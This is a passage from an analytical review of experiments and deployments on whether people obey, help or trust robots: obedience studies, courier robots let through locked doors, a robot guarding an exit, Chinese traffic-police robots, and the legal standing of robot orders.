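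People also worked more slowly for the robot. The university reported that they averaged 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 under the human, and renamed 224 files instead of 355. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a typical worker who took more than three times as long per file would have finished about 100 in the same period, not 224. A few people who almost stopped working may have raised the average time per file. If so, the 37% drop in files renamed better reflects what an employer would notice.

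A watching robot's effect on people's work can depend on how it has treated them. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes an experiment in which people talked to a robot and then took the Stroop test, which asks them to name the ink colour of a colour word. People whose robot had been contemptuous towards them did notably better while it watched, improving about as much as people in earlier experiments had under human supervisors. A pleasant robot made no difference. But the Stroop test measures attention, and people may concentrate harder near an unpleasant robot without accepting it as a boss.

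### Why the results differ

People obeyed the robot and the human equally in the shock experiment, but they obeyed humans more in all the others. The equal scores are the easiest result to explain, because they reflect a ceiling effect. When nearly everyone obeys, a human has little room to do better than a robot. Grzyb and Dolinski used the same ten-switch procedure with a human experimenter, and 36 of the 40 people in their standard condition (90%) went to 150 volts, the same share as with the robot. A robot could match a professor at 150 volts even if half its volunteers would refuse to continue by 450 volts.

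With only 20 people in each group, the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference. A result of 18 out of 20 in both groups is compatible with a true gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The evidence that most people will press the switches for a robot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so as readily as for a professor.

Small samples also account for much of the apparent disagreement between the Manitoba and Polish results on renaming files. In Manitoba, 6 of 13 people obeyed the Nao, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 75%, and 12 of 14 obeyed the man, which is compatible with a rate of 57% to 98%. The Polish figures of 63% and 75% fall within those ranges. Researchers would need about 230 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap like the one in Poland.

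A larger number of participants would not remove the differences between the tasks. Pressing ten switches takes little time, and each shock is only slightly stronger than the one before. Renaming files for 80 minutes gives people plenty of time to get fed up and to find out that nothing happens when they argue.

Refusing may also be less embarrassing with a robot. Grzyb and Dolinski review several explanations of Milgram's results. Milgram himself thought that people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. Another explanation is that they continue because they identify with science. A third is that they dread confronting the experimenter face to face. In the versions of Milgram's experiment that let people stop without a direct clash, about 11% obeyed to the end, compared with about 55% in the other versions. If this third explanation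 is right, people should obey robots less, because they mind less about being rude to them. Vice reports that the Manitoba participants complained more crassly to the Nao than to the man, sometimes swearing, and Haring and colleagues saw people use strong language with their robot coaches too. Nobody has yet tested whether embarrassment accounts for the gap between obedience to robots and obedience to people.

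Participants may not have seen the robot as the one in charge. When people refused, the Nao told them it was informing the lead researcher, who was in another room, that the experiment was over. According to Vice, several seemed nervous or guilty, and one begged the robot not to tell him. Cormier and colleagues wrote of a "deflection" of authority from the robot to a person. Their cover story may have encouraged this, because they said they were helping the engineering department test a new robot, which made the Nao something under test as well as a supervisor.

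Chang, Rea and colleagues argue in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that the robots in Manitoba and at the Air Force Academy got their authority from the human researchers who had to introduce them as experimenter or coach. An android built to look like a famous professor got people to shred documents, but only because they knew who the professor was. However, Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no difference in obedience between robots that people thought were autonomous and one under remote control. This is some evidence that participants were not simply obeying whoever they imagined was at the controls, though they may still have been obeying the university.

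### Does a position of authority help?

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) reported an experiment at the University of Toronto in which people listened to a robot less when it was put in charge. They distinguished formal authority, the role itself, from real authority, control over rewards and penalties.

The 32 participants worked on memory tasks and puzzles with Pepper. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter, with nobody else in the room. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. People gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then answered again. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* puts Pepper's persuasiveness at about 60% as a helper, compared with about 25% with men and 45% with women as the experimenter.

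According to U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the two groups differed in Pepper's role and in whether a human was running the session. Pepper's control of the money doesn't explain why it was less persuasive in one group, because it controlled the money in both. Every participant, including those who had Pepper as a helper, did the tasks once with Pepper paying for correct answers and once with Pepper charging for wrong ones.

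Saunderson's explanation is that an authority has to seem legitimate, which requires people to feel that they share its goals and to trust it to achieve them. Pepper had no history with the participants to build that trust. The participants may also have been uneasy. Saunderson watched through a camera as they came in, looked around for the person in charge and stayed visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. He also speculates that men felt threatened by a robot in charge, but each group had only 16 people, men and women combined, so researchers would need to test the difference between the sexes in a larger experiment before trying to explain it.

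The Toronto and Manitoba results are compatible because the two robots had different tasks. Pepper offered answers to puzzles, which takes expertise, and being the experimenter doesn't make anyone better at puzzles. The Nao told people to keep working. A position of authority could plausibly make people more likely to follow orders but no more likely to take advice, or even less likely to take it if they resent hearing the boss's opinion.

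Authority did increase influence in another experiment about decisions. Hou, Lee and Jung (2023), in *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, put each participant in a team with a human and a robot. According to McClurg's (2025) summary in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, whichever of the two had authority had significantly more influence on the participant. Hou, Lee and Jung go further in their subtitle and say that robots in power can have more influence than humans. McClurg also cites work by Sembroski and colleagues in which people complied more with a robot that they thought had more authority than the experimenter. However, other research suggests that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish them.

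The team experiment had a human adviser as well as a robot, while Toronto had only Pepper, and this may explain much of the difference. Someone who hears from both a human and a robot has to decide whom to listen to, and knowing which one is in charge helps them decide. In Toronto, people didn't have to make that choice, so Pepper's title only changed how they felt about it. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by adding a human adviser to the Toronto procedure.

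Newer work also favours legitimacy as the explanation. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, examine how the legitimacy of a leader's power affects compliance. A review on the website CHI 2026 map finds their three studies persuasive, but mainly for assigned roles and controlled decisions.

People can also comply more with a robot while seeing less authority in it. Chang and colleagues showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of Pepper as a museum guide. In one set, it chatted freely, varied its pauses and commented on things behind its back. The researchers expected this to make it seem more capable and more authoritative. In the other, it gave curt answers and moved in straight lines. Viewers then imagined Pepper asking them for four favours, such as filling in a questionnaire. On average, they agreed to 3.53 of the four for the livelier robot and 3.42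 for the curt one, but rated the livelier one slightly lower on authority. Agreeing required nothing of them beyond watching a 30-second video, and nearly everyone said yes to most requests, so this is another experiment in which compliance had little room to rise. In their comments, most said the decision was theirs, whatever authority the robot had. A few thought it did have authority because it represented the museum.

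### Taller robots

Taller people tend to have more authority, and others comply with them more readily. Haring and colleagues used Baxter, a six-foot robot, partly because they suspected that their first robots were too small and cute to command anyone, but people did not obey it any more readily.

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, used a service table on wheels rather than a humanoid. They built it from stackable modules so they could change its height from 95 to 132 cm and leave everything else the same. Each of 44 students finished a short test and was told the experiment was over. While the researcher was out, the table rolled in with a tablet showing an invitation to answer 300 more questions. A hidden operator steered the table, which did not speak.

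Most students picked up the tablet, 17 of 22 with the short table and 15 of 22 with the tall one. But those with the short table answered an average of 132.9 questions, compared with 80.6 for those with the tall one. The tall table also made people more uncomfortable, with an average discomfort rating of 2.74 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.87 for the short one. Both differences were right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so they need to be replicated before anyone shortens a robot because of them.

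The students in this experiment had little reason to think that the table was in charge. They said they had helped out of kindness or curiosity, and people may be more willing to do favours for a less intimidating table. Height might still matter when a person speaks through the machine. Faber and colleagues cite a 2013 study of telepresence robots, which carry a remote person's face and voice. People in that study granted the remote speaker less authority when the robot was shorter than they were.

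## Robots at locked doors and closed exits

Researchers have tested robots that ask to be let in at a locked door and robots that stand in front of an exit and tell people not to use it. A resident with a key card decides whether to let the robot in, while a robot at an exit acts as a guard. In most of these experiments, people didn't know they were taking part until afterwards, unlike the people who take orders from a robot supervising their work, who have agreed to take part.

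### A robot that asks to come in

The Harvard robot was either plain or disguised as a Robot Grub courier. When disguised, it added, "I am making a delivery." The robot repeated itself if people stopped walking, and said "Please" if they ignored it and went on towards the door. The door closed too fast for the robot to follow anyone in, so people had to let it in deliberately, by holding the door or pressing the button for wheelchair users.

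Booth and colleagues counted each group, usually a pair, as one trial.

| Version | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to get out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to get in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Food courier, asking to get in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Two of the differences are statistically significant. Groups let the robot in more often than people on their own did (p = 0.024), and the robot disguised as a courier got in more often than the plain robot (p = 0.001). The disguise seems to have mattered mainly to people who were alone, because most groups let the robot in whatever it looked like.

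Groups helped more often than individuals partly because it takes only one willing person to hold a door. If each member of a pair had the same 19% chance of helping as someone alone, at least one of them would help about 34% of the time. The groups helped 71% of the time, so being with others probably changed people's behaviour as well. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by having others around and kept their doubts to themselves. Some groups also laughed about the robot and called it cool, which may have been enough for them to let it in.

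The comparison between letting the robot in and letting it out is much weaker. The researchers expected people to help more with getting out, because a robot that is leaving is less of a threat to residents. Students on their own helped it leave twice as often as they helped it enter, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.181), and Booth and colleagues conclude that people were equally likely to help in either direction. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. It had 10 people in one version and 16 in the other, and would have needed about 70 in each to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

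*In automaton we trust*, the Harvard engineering school's own account of the study, reports that only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. The robot just repeated its request, and that student's group let it in anyway. A few people were much more careful, including one who shouted for the security guard and another who backed away and went in by a different door about 20 metres away.

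### The students who mentioned a bomb

Seven of the eight individuals who mentioned a bomb helped the robot, as did six of the seven groups that mentioned one. When nobody mentioned a bomb, people helped in 51% of trials. This difference is the experiment's most startling result but one of its weakest, and Booth and colleagues call it only a trend (p = 0.078). It is not good evidence that suspecting a bomb makes people more likely to open a door.

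The interviews could have produced the trend. According to the paper, the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question prompts people to list worries, while someone could answer the second with "I was in a hurry" and not mention a bomb. In 18 trials, people declined the interview. Some helpers may also have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about concerns, after they had let the robot in.

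A few students probably opened the door for the robot even though they thought it might be carrying a bomb. Booth and colleagues suggest that these students left the possible threat for someone else to handle, which is easy to do in a building with guards and staff.

Oregon State University faced a real threat of this kind in October 2023, when someone claimed that there was a bomb in the campus's food delivery robots. The university warned everyone, "Do not open robots," and told them to keep away, according to the Associated Press's *Person suspected of making food delivery robot bomb threat* (2023). KGW reports that a technician inspected the robots and found no explosives, and that police arrested a suspect. Unlike the Harvard students, who had a few seconds to decide whether a sign about strangers applied to a robot, people at Oregon State had an instruction from someone with the authority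 to give it.

### How often humans get in the same way

In the Harvard experiment, Booth and colleagues never sent a person without a key card to the same doors, so the results can't show whether students trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a stranger. They found no research on how often people get into dormitories by following residents, but they cite tests at US airports in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts (95%).

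*Aviation Security* (Stefani, 2000) gives a lower figure for a wider range of methods, including walking in through cargo facilities. Testers from the US Transportation Department got into secure areas at eight airports in 117 of 173 attempts (68%). Most of the testers who then boarded aircraft could do so only because employees had not taken basic steps, such as checking that a door had closed or challenging a person who followed them through it. The Federal Aviation Administration's own testers got in 56% of the time in spring 1999 and 31% a year later. At one airport where employees kept letting people through, the problem stopped when the airport posted guards at the doors.

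By these standards, the plain robot did poorly as an intruder, getting past 19% of people on their own, while the courier, at 76%, did about as well as a human. The comparison is rough, because airport staff in 1999 differ from students in 2016, but it doesn't support the idea that people are less cautious with robots than with people. The students may well have been warier of an unexplained robot than they would have been of an unexplained student.

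### Why an errand works as a credential

In 2000, undercover agents from the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, used fake police badges to try to enter 19 federal sites and two airports. GAO's *Security Breaches* (2000) reports that they got into all 21 and that nobody challenged the badges. Carrying a box of food can work about as well, even though it suggests only that someone inside has ordered lunch, not that the carrier has a right to enter.

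Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tested whether staff would let a robot into a secured building when their employers had told them not to let anyone in. They placed Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, near the entrance of a building in Ghent, Belgium, that housed a library and a research institute. A hidden operator spoke through the robot and asked staff to hold the door. Staff let it in during about 40% of roughly 20 encounters. When the robot returned around lunchtime as a pizza courier, they let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters.

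The researchers call this a proof of concept, and the numbers are too small to show more. The pizza version was also tested second, so some of the staff may already have seen the robot. Still, the result fits the one from Harvard. Kaspersky's *Social exposure* (2019), a statement by the security company that worked with the Ghent team, adds that the box carried the name of a well-known takeaway chain. The robot therefore had the apparent authority of a real company that hadn't sent it.

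A name on a parcel can be enough to get people to enter a room that looks private. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, asked students at the University of Nevada, Reno, to follow a remote-controlled robot around a library and drop off the three parcels it carried. At the second stop, the robot halted outside an open common room that had no sign but looked private. When the parcels had no labels, nine of the 11 students who took part alone left one on the corridor floor, and one of them called the room "eerie". When the parcel was labelled with the name of someone who had an office there, five of seven went in, and three of those carried it into the person's office. All seven pairs of friends went in, with or without a label.

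In Nevada, the students themselves crossed the line, and the label gave them a reason to. At Harvard, many of those who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, but nobody who met the courier gave that as a reason for helping or refusing. The courier's errand also involves a third person, who goes without dinner if the door stays shut. Perhaps most importantly, the errand suggests that somebody inside has already approved the visit.

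People go wrong at that last step. A resident who orders cookies can come down and let the courier in, but the order doesn't entitle the courier to go through any door that a passing stranger will hold. The cookies make the robot's story more believable, but the stranger can't know whether anyone ordered them.

### A robot that says the exit is closed

In an experiment published in 2018, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney stationed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of one of the main exits of a public building on two Sunday afternoons. When it detected a face, it turned towards the person and said in a low voice that the exit was closed, which was untrue, and that they should use the other one, 30 metres away. The robot stood in front of the door and the button that opened it, but left enough room to walk round. It ran autonomously, and nobody had recruited the passers-by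 or told them that it had any authority to close a door.

In the first version, the robot also held a sign with the same message, and 29 of 37 people (78%) used the other exit. In the second, the robot had no sign but rose to its full height and spread its arms if someone kept coming, and 29 of 48 people (60%) obeyed.

People rated the second robot more aggressive than the first (2.35 compared with 1.73 on a five-point scale). The researchers had expected aggression to make people obey, but concluded that it hadn't. Fewer people obeyed the second robot, and those who obeyed rated it slightly less aggressive (2.28) than those who walked past it did (2.44).

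Neither comparison is a fair test. The aggressive robot also had no sign, and the sign may have persuaded people. The difference between 78% and 60% could also be chance (p is about 0.08). More seriously, the robot spread its arms only at people who had ignored its first instruction. Those who obeyed straight away never saw its most aggressive behaviour, so they had less reason to call it aggressive.

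The researchers think people obeyed the robot because they trusted it. They base this partly on the safety scores, which were higher among those who obeyed (2.92 compared with 2.33). But the question, as printed in the paper, defined a score of 5 as extremely unsafe. Taken literally, the scores mean that the people who obeyed felt less safe, which would suggest fear rather than trust. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

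The other exit was also very close, so obeying a wrong instruction was only a minor inconvenience. If squeezing past a robot to find the door closed is four times as annoying as a needless 30-metre walk, people should take the walk if the robot has more than a one-in-five chance of being right. The robot could plausibly have been right, since buildings do close doors on Sundays. People could also have taken "this exit is closed" as information, without supposing that the robot had authority to command them or thinking about its legal standing.

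Some people who seemed to obey the robot may only have been avoiding it. The Harvard student who backed away and used a door 20 metres away was counted as refusing to help, but the same behaviour would have counted as obedience in Sydney. The Sydney researchers propose testing a longer detour, which would show how much inconvenience people will accept when a robot gives the instruction. Another useful test would be to tape a paper notice to the door and see how many people obey it.

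The robot's last stop in the Nevada experiment was an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound, and nobody opened it. Washburn and colleagues conclude that the students did not overtrust the robot, but the robot never asked them to open the door. It beeped, and in some trials it waited for a minute or nudged the door. The three people who saw the nudging thought the robot had malfunctioned. In a separate test at another door, people understood the robot's request only when it used words.

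On a different route, the robot stopped beside a similar emergency exit, and the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had noticed the exit. Six of 14 had noticed it when the robot only beeped, compared with none of six when it spoke. The difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, a robot that talks draws attention away from the signs people need to judge its instructions, as the guide robot in the staged fire may have done.

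### Helping without trusting

Many of the Harvard students who let the robot in may just have been trying to help. One admitted they did it only to get a video for Snapchat.

Studies of robots in the street suggest that people often help a robot because it seems weak, and that authority has little to do with it. In *More than just a Tool* (2024), a study of delivery robots as road users, seven of 12 participants did something to help, and one felt more obliged to act because the robot didn't seem able to manage. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) reports interviews with passers-by who had helped a robot that was uncertain what to do. One "felt good" that it had approached and wanted help, and five said they felt closer to it.

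The same impulse can lead people to override somebody else's authority. In September 2022, a food delivery robot reached the police tape around a suspected shooting at Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, and a cameraman lifted the tape to let it through, according to Gizmodo. Serve Robotics, which ran the robot, told TechCrunch that a remote human operator had decided to cross. Neither the cameraman nor the operator had the right to decide that the robot could enter.

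There is also some evidence that trust played a part. At Harvard, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help (r = 0.38, p = 0.005). But they rated their trust after the encounter, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done. The effect of the courier disguise is harder to explain by kindness alone, because the plain robot needed the same help and people who were alone mostly didn't give it.

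Kindness to a stranger usually depends on assuming that the stranger is harmless. Tony Belpaeme, one of the Ghent researchers, says in Kaspersky's statement that people tend not to consider the risks and assume that a robot is benevolent. Someone who never thinks about the risk might be better described as careless than as trusting in Wagner and Arkin's sense, which requires a belief about what the robot will do. The distinction matters to whoever runs the building, because a warning that robots can be unreliable won't do much for a resident who is just being polite. That resident may need an easy excuse to refuse, or a guard who refuses for them.

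### Now that real robots make deliveries

When the Harvard students met their robot, the website of its fictional company advertised food delivery as "coming soon". Real companies now deliver food by robot on a large scale. Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) puts Serve Robotics' fleet at 2,000 robots, though The Spokesman-Review's *Serve Robotics expands DoorDash deal, adds Grubhub post-Uber Split* reports that 792 were active on an average day in the second quarter of 2026.

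Familiarity removes some reasons for helping robots, since few people will hold a door to get a video of something they see every day. It doesn't seem to make people treat robots as authorities either. In the crowded streets observed for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), people consistently gave way to delivery robots, but they also fiddled with the robots' antennas and opened their food compartments. In *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, Jacobs describes videos of people kicking delivery robots.

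The errand, however, has become much more believable. Suppose letting in an impostor is 500 times as bad as leaving a genuine courier robot outside for a few minutes. Opening the door then makes sense only if more than about 99.8% of such robots are genuine. A student in 2016 who had never heard of Robot Grub could hardly have been that sure, but a resident who sees dozens of real ones every week could be, and might be right to help. The same reasoning would also lead that resident to let in an attacker's robot if it were a convincing copy.

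A robot's appearance is also becoming a poorer guide to who sent it. Serve Robotics' *Serve Launches Robot Delivery with Wonder* (2026) introduces Characters, an advertising product that gives brands their own interactive robots. The first is a talking robot wrapped to look like a hamburger. Passers-by can see which brand paid for the wrapping, but they may not be able to tell whose food is inside or who is controlling the robot.

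Some buildings are starting to let robots in without leaving the decision to residents. 황 (2026) reports in *배달로봇 스스로 엘베 타고 집 앞 도착... 배민의 D2D 승부수* that in Seoul, the company behind the delivery app Baemin agreed with a property manager in November 2026 to connect its robots to the entrance doors and lifts of apartment blocks. Until now its robots have stopped at the ground floor. One Shanghai complex that keeps human couriers out already lets a robot through the gate and up to people's doors, according to 上观新闻's *社区不让外卖骑手进？* (2026).

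If every authorised robot can connect to a door and open it, a robot's request for a resident to hold the door is good evidence that the robot is unauthorised, unless its connection has failed. But most doors have no such connection, and engineers are also building robots that use human help. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that can press a door's button but skips that step if it detects someone holding the door open. It did so correctly in nine of ten trials with an obstacle in its path. Unless such a robot can prove its authorisation, the person holding the door can't tell whether it is allowed inside.

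## Police, security and traffic robots

Students at a locked door had to guess who had sent the robot. People who meet a robot in a police cap will assume that the police sent it, and in several Chinese cities they are right. It is much less obvious what the police have authorized the robot to do.

### The traffic robots of Hangzhou

On 1 May 2026, the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 traffic robots on duty around West Lake and in its main commercial districts. Each robot is 1.88 metres tall and moves on four wheels. According to *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily, 2026), the robots' black caps and reflective vests copy the look of the city's traffic officers.

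The robot makes the standard police arm gestures for going straight, stopping and turning, in time with the traffic lights. It also watches for e-bike riders without helmets, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red, and speaks to them. People's Daily describes one case in which it told a "gentleman in black" that he had gone past the line, asked him to reverse and thanked him. He moved back at once. Tourists can ask it the way to the metro.

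China's traffic robots cannot stop, fine or arrest anyone. If a rider ignores three reminders, the system saves the evidence and sends it to a warning centre run by the traffic police. An officer there decides what happens next, according to Popa (2026) in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* reports that members of the public can reach the local police through a robot's emergency function. Officers can also monitor the robots and send them to new positions from a central platform, though nobody steers them.

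The robots' maker, SUPCON Information, told Reuters in August that the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and had helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the city's traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. In September, LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) gave newer figures from the traffic police, who said the robots had deterred more than 230,000 violations. Unless somebody checked what each person did after being warned, that is probably just the number of warnings issued.

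The number of warnings doesn't show whether people ride more safely. The robots issued about 25,000 in their first eight weeks, to late June, and almost six times as many in the next eight. Longer hours may explain much of the increase, because the first 25,000 came from only 648 hours of service, about 43 per robot. LaPresse also reports that upgraded robots can turn to face the traffic, whereas earlier ones could watch only one direction. If the monthly violation counts came from the robots, such changes would distort comparisons over time. A better test would use fixed cameras to count violations at junctions with robots and at similar junctions without them.

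SUPCON says the robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy, but many of their warnings could still be wrong. If 1,000 riders pass, 100 of them without helmets, and the robot judges 95% of each group correctly, it will warn 95 riders without helmets and 45 riders with them. About a third of its warnings will therefore be wrong. A rider who is wearing a helmet can ignore the mistake, but that error rate would be unacceptable for fines, so much depends on the officer at the warning centre.

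A camera that mistakes an unusual helmet for a hat may do so each time, so three reminders are not three independent checks. The officer may also accept the robot's file without checking it carefully, which would be automation bias. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh warned in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019) that officers could lose core skills as machines take over parts of their work. An officer who no longer stands at junctions may become worse at judging a robot's reports from them.

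### Caps, badges and job titles

SUPCON told Reuters that nearly 50 of its robots were working in about eight cities, and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. AiMOGA Robotics makes a similar machine, a humanoid that wears a police uniform, a white cap and the badge number "Intelligent Police Unit R001" in Wuhu, according to Xinhua's *AI-powered "RoboCops" take up traffic duties in Chinese cities* (2026). Guangzhou Daily's *Robotic traffic police commander debuts in Shenzhen* (2026) describes a robot in a "Shenzhen Traffic Police" vest. It works with no officer at the junction and whistles sharply when it detects a violation, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026).

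Official descriptions add to the impression that the robots have authority. Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) describes two robots as serving as "auxiliary police officers", and Hangzhou government's *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026) calls the 15 robots there a "traffic enforcement team", though they don't do any enforcement themselves. City News Service's *Hangzhou AI Traffic Robot Hits the Streets* quotes an officer who described some of an earlier pilot robot's work more accurately, saying it could switch between "traffic guidance" and "civil persuasion".

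People seem to respond to the reminders. In October, a robot in Jingzhou told an e-bike rider to put on a helmet, and the startled rider smiled sheepishly and took one out of the basket, according to People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026). But state media chose these examples to introduce the robots, and the examples don't show how many riders ignored the reminders. A Jingzhou officer said that many visitors accept the reminders more readily because the approach is new. If he is right, some of the effect will wear off as the robots become familiar.

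### A police robot that could not call the police

In 2019, the police department of Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles, was trying out a patrol robot in a public park. The robot, a K5 leased from the Silicon Valley company Knightscope, was about five feet tall, weighed almost 400 pounds and had "POLICE" written on its egg-shaped body.

When a fight broke out in the car park, a visitor, Cogo Guebara, ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button. It told her to step out of the way, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). She kept pressing, then crouched in front of the camera in case it had to detect her face. When nothing happened, a man with her called 911. The robot continued along its route, humming and stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with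 a bleeding head.

The button and the live video connected to Knightscope, not to the police. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC News that the department was not advertising those features because it was still working out its procedures. It had put up no signs explaining the robot because it did not want to advertise it falsely. But the word "POLICE" and the button already suggested that people could use the robot to contact the police.

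Guebara ignored the only order the robot gave her, which was to move, but she misplaced her trust in its role, expecting a police robot with an emergency button to be able to call the police. Nothing she could see suggested otherwise, so it is hard to call her careless. The department and the company knew where the calls went, and either could have taped over the button.

The AI Incident Database automatically labels *Incident 77* as "lack of capability or robustness", which seems a poor description of the cause. Sharper cameras and better software in the K5 would not have helped Guebara, but a line to the police dispatcher would have, even on a much simpler machine.

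Uncertainty about what the robot could do was part of its purpose. Stacey Stephens, a Knightscope executive, told NBC News that people might imagine it had grand abilities and decide to go elsewhere. Overestimating the robot may deter a thief, but it may also make a victim lose time in an emergency, and both see the same word on its side. The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because a notice to call 911 would have protected Guebara without revealing anything about the cameras to a thief.

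The evidence that the robot deterred crime is also weak. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) cites Knightscope's claim that crime reports in Huntington Park fell by 46% and arrests rose by 27%. It advises great caution about these figures because the city's police chief admitted he had few examples of arrests that resulted from the robot. A fall in crime reports is also a poor measure of the robot's success, since its emergency button did not reach the police.

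### Does anyone have to obey?

Traffic rules already require most of what a Hangzhou robot tells people to do. A driver has to stop at a red light whether or not the robot raises its arm, and a rider told to reverse behind the line had to stop behind it anyway. Someone who obeys because they wrongly think the robot has the power to command them is still doing what the rules require. The robot's authority matters only when its order goes beyond the existing rules or contradicts them, for example if it waves a driver through a red light.

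China's Road Traffic Safety Law, as amended in 2021, requires road users to follow traffic signals, but if a traffic police officer is directing traffic in person, they must follow the officer. California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful order from a uniformed peace officer carrying out duties under the code. Under state law, only people can be peace officers. Neither rule mentions robots, and on a plain reading neither obliges anyone to obey a robot acting on its own.

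Popa writes that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. This explains why the robots do not detain people, but it does not settle whether drivers must follow the robots' gestures, because directing traffic is a different power from detaining people.

A robot's order could still become binding in two ways. If an officer speaks through the robot, the order is the officer's, and the robot only relays it under delegated authority. A stricter court might object that California requires the officer to be in uniform, which a driver cannot check over a loudspeaker. Lawmakers could also give robots the same legal standing as traffic lights, which are not people either but which drivers must obey because the law makes them signals. A court might decide that a robot whose arms move with the lights is part of the signal, but that argument would fail if the robot and the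 lights gave conflicting signals.

Without such a rule, the driver bears the legal risk of trusting a robot too much. Following a robot through a red light may be an offence, even though following an officer through it is legal. A uniform makes this mistake more likely, because drivers recognise an officer by the cap, the vest and the gestures, and these robots have all of them. Sounds can also mislead. In Luxembourg, repeated blasts on an officer's whistle mean a compulsory stop, and the penalty for disobeying a traffic officer is €145 and two licence points, according to Luxembourg Police. A driver from there could easily take the Shenzhen robot's whistle for an order.

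Isaacs and colleagues distinguish between rules that restrain the police and rules that give them powers, which can help lawmakers decide whether robots should have the power to direct traffic. Rules that restrain the police, such as the requirement to get a warrant before searching a home, should generally apply to robots too, because an unjustified search does as much harm when a robot carries it out. Other rules give officers powers, often because officers face danger and have to decide quickly. American police, for example, may pat down a suspect for weapons to protect themselves, but a robot with its operator miles away doesn't need that protection. Isaacs and colleagues therefore argue that lawmakers should not give robots such powers automatically, but should ask whether they want robots to do the job at all and whether robots need as much latitude as officers.

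The case for traffic robots is fairly good, because the work is repetitive and keeps officers standing beside traffic in the heat and rain. But officers are allowed to overrule the lights because they can see an ambulance coming or a cyclist lying in the road, and can judge what to do. A robot that only repeats the lights does not need this authority, and any robot given it would first have to be shown to handle ambulances and accidents at least as well as an officer.

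Isaacs and colleagues also want elected bodies to approve police robots under narrow definitions, so that the police have to ask again when the machines gain new abilities. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, prefers uniform national rules in the United States and suggests making federal money for robots conditional on following them. She points to body cameras, which many American departments adopted before they had detailed policies on how to use them. Her main concern is robots that can use force, but differing local rules would also be a problem for traffic robots. Drivers often cross city boundaries and could not be expected to remember which cities treat a robot's raised arm as an order and which treat it as only a reminder.

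### When the robot's direction is wrong

If a traffic robot waves a car through a red light and the car hits a cyclist, the driver may be at fault for running the light. But the police chose to put the robot there and dress it as an officer, and the manufacturer built the faulty machine. Joh asks whether the robot, the manufacturer, the software engineer or the human operator should be blamed for a police robot's mistakes, and leaves the question open.

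American law makes it hard to recover money from the police. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, officials do not have to pay for violating a right unless earlier cases had clearly established it, which in practice means cases with almost identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after officers released a police dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on someone who is lying down, but the court decided that the two situations were not similar enough. Nearly every new kind of police robot will create situations that no court has considered. The cyclist might avoid this problem by suing for negligence instead, though other immunities may then protect the city.

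Injured people may therefore sue the manufacturer. Isaacs and colleagues draw on legal work about driverless cars, in which responsibility tends to move from the driver to the manufacturer as the car takes over more of the driving. They also discuss letting courts infer from the accident itself that the robot's code was faulty, unless the manufacturer produces contrary evidence. This would suit traffic robots because the robot's records should include its arm movements and the colour of the light, and the cyclist has no other way to get them. Because some victims will still go without compensation, Isaacs and colleagues propose a scheme to pay them outside the courts.

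These rules would do little to help a driver who obeyed the robot in good faith. The police could reduce the risk to such drivers by programming the robot to drop its arms whenever it loses contact with the traffic lights, and by telling drivers that the lights always take priority.

### Punishment by a robot

*Castigation by Robot* argues that positions of authority often require the ability to punish, and that robots in such positions would need it too. But one small experiment suggests that many people would not accept punishment from a robot.

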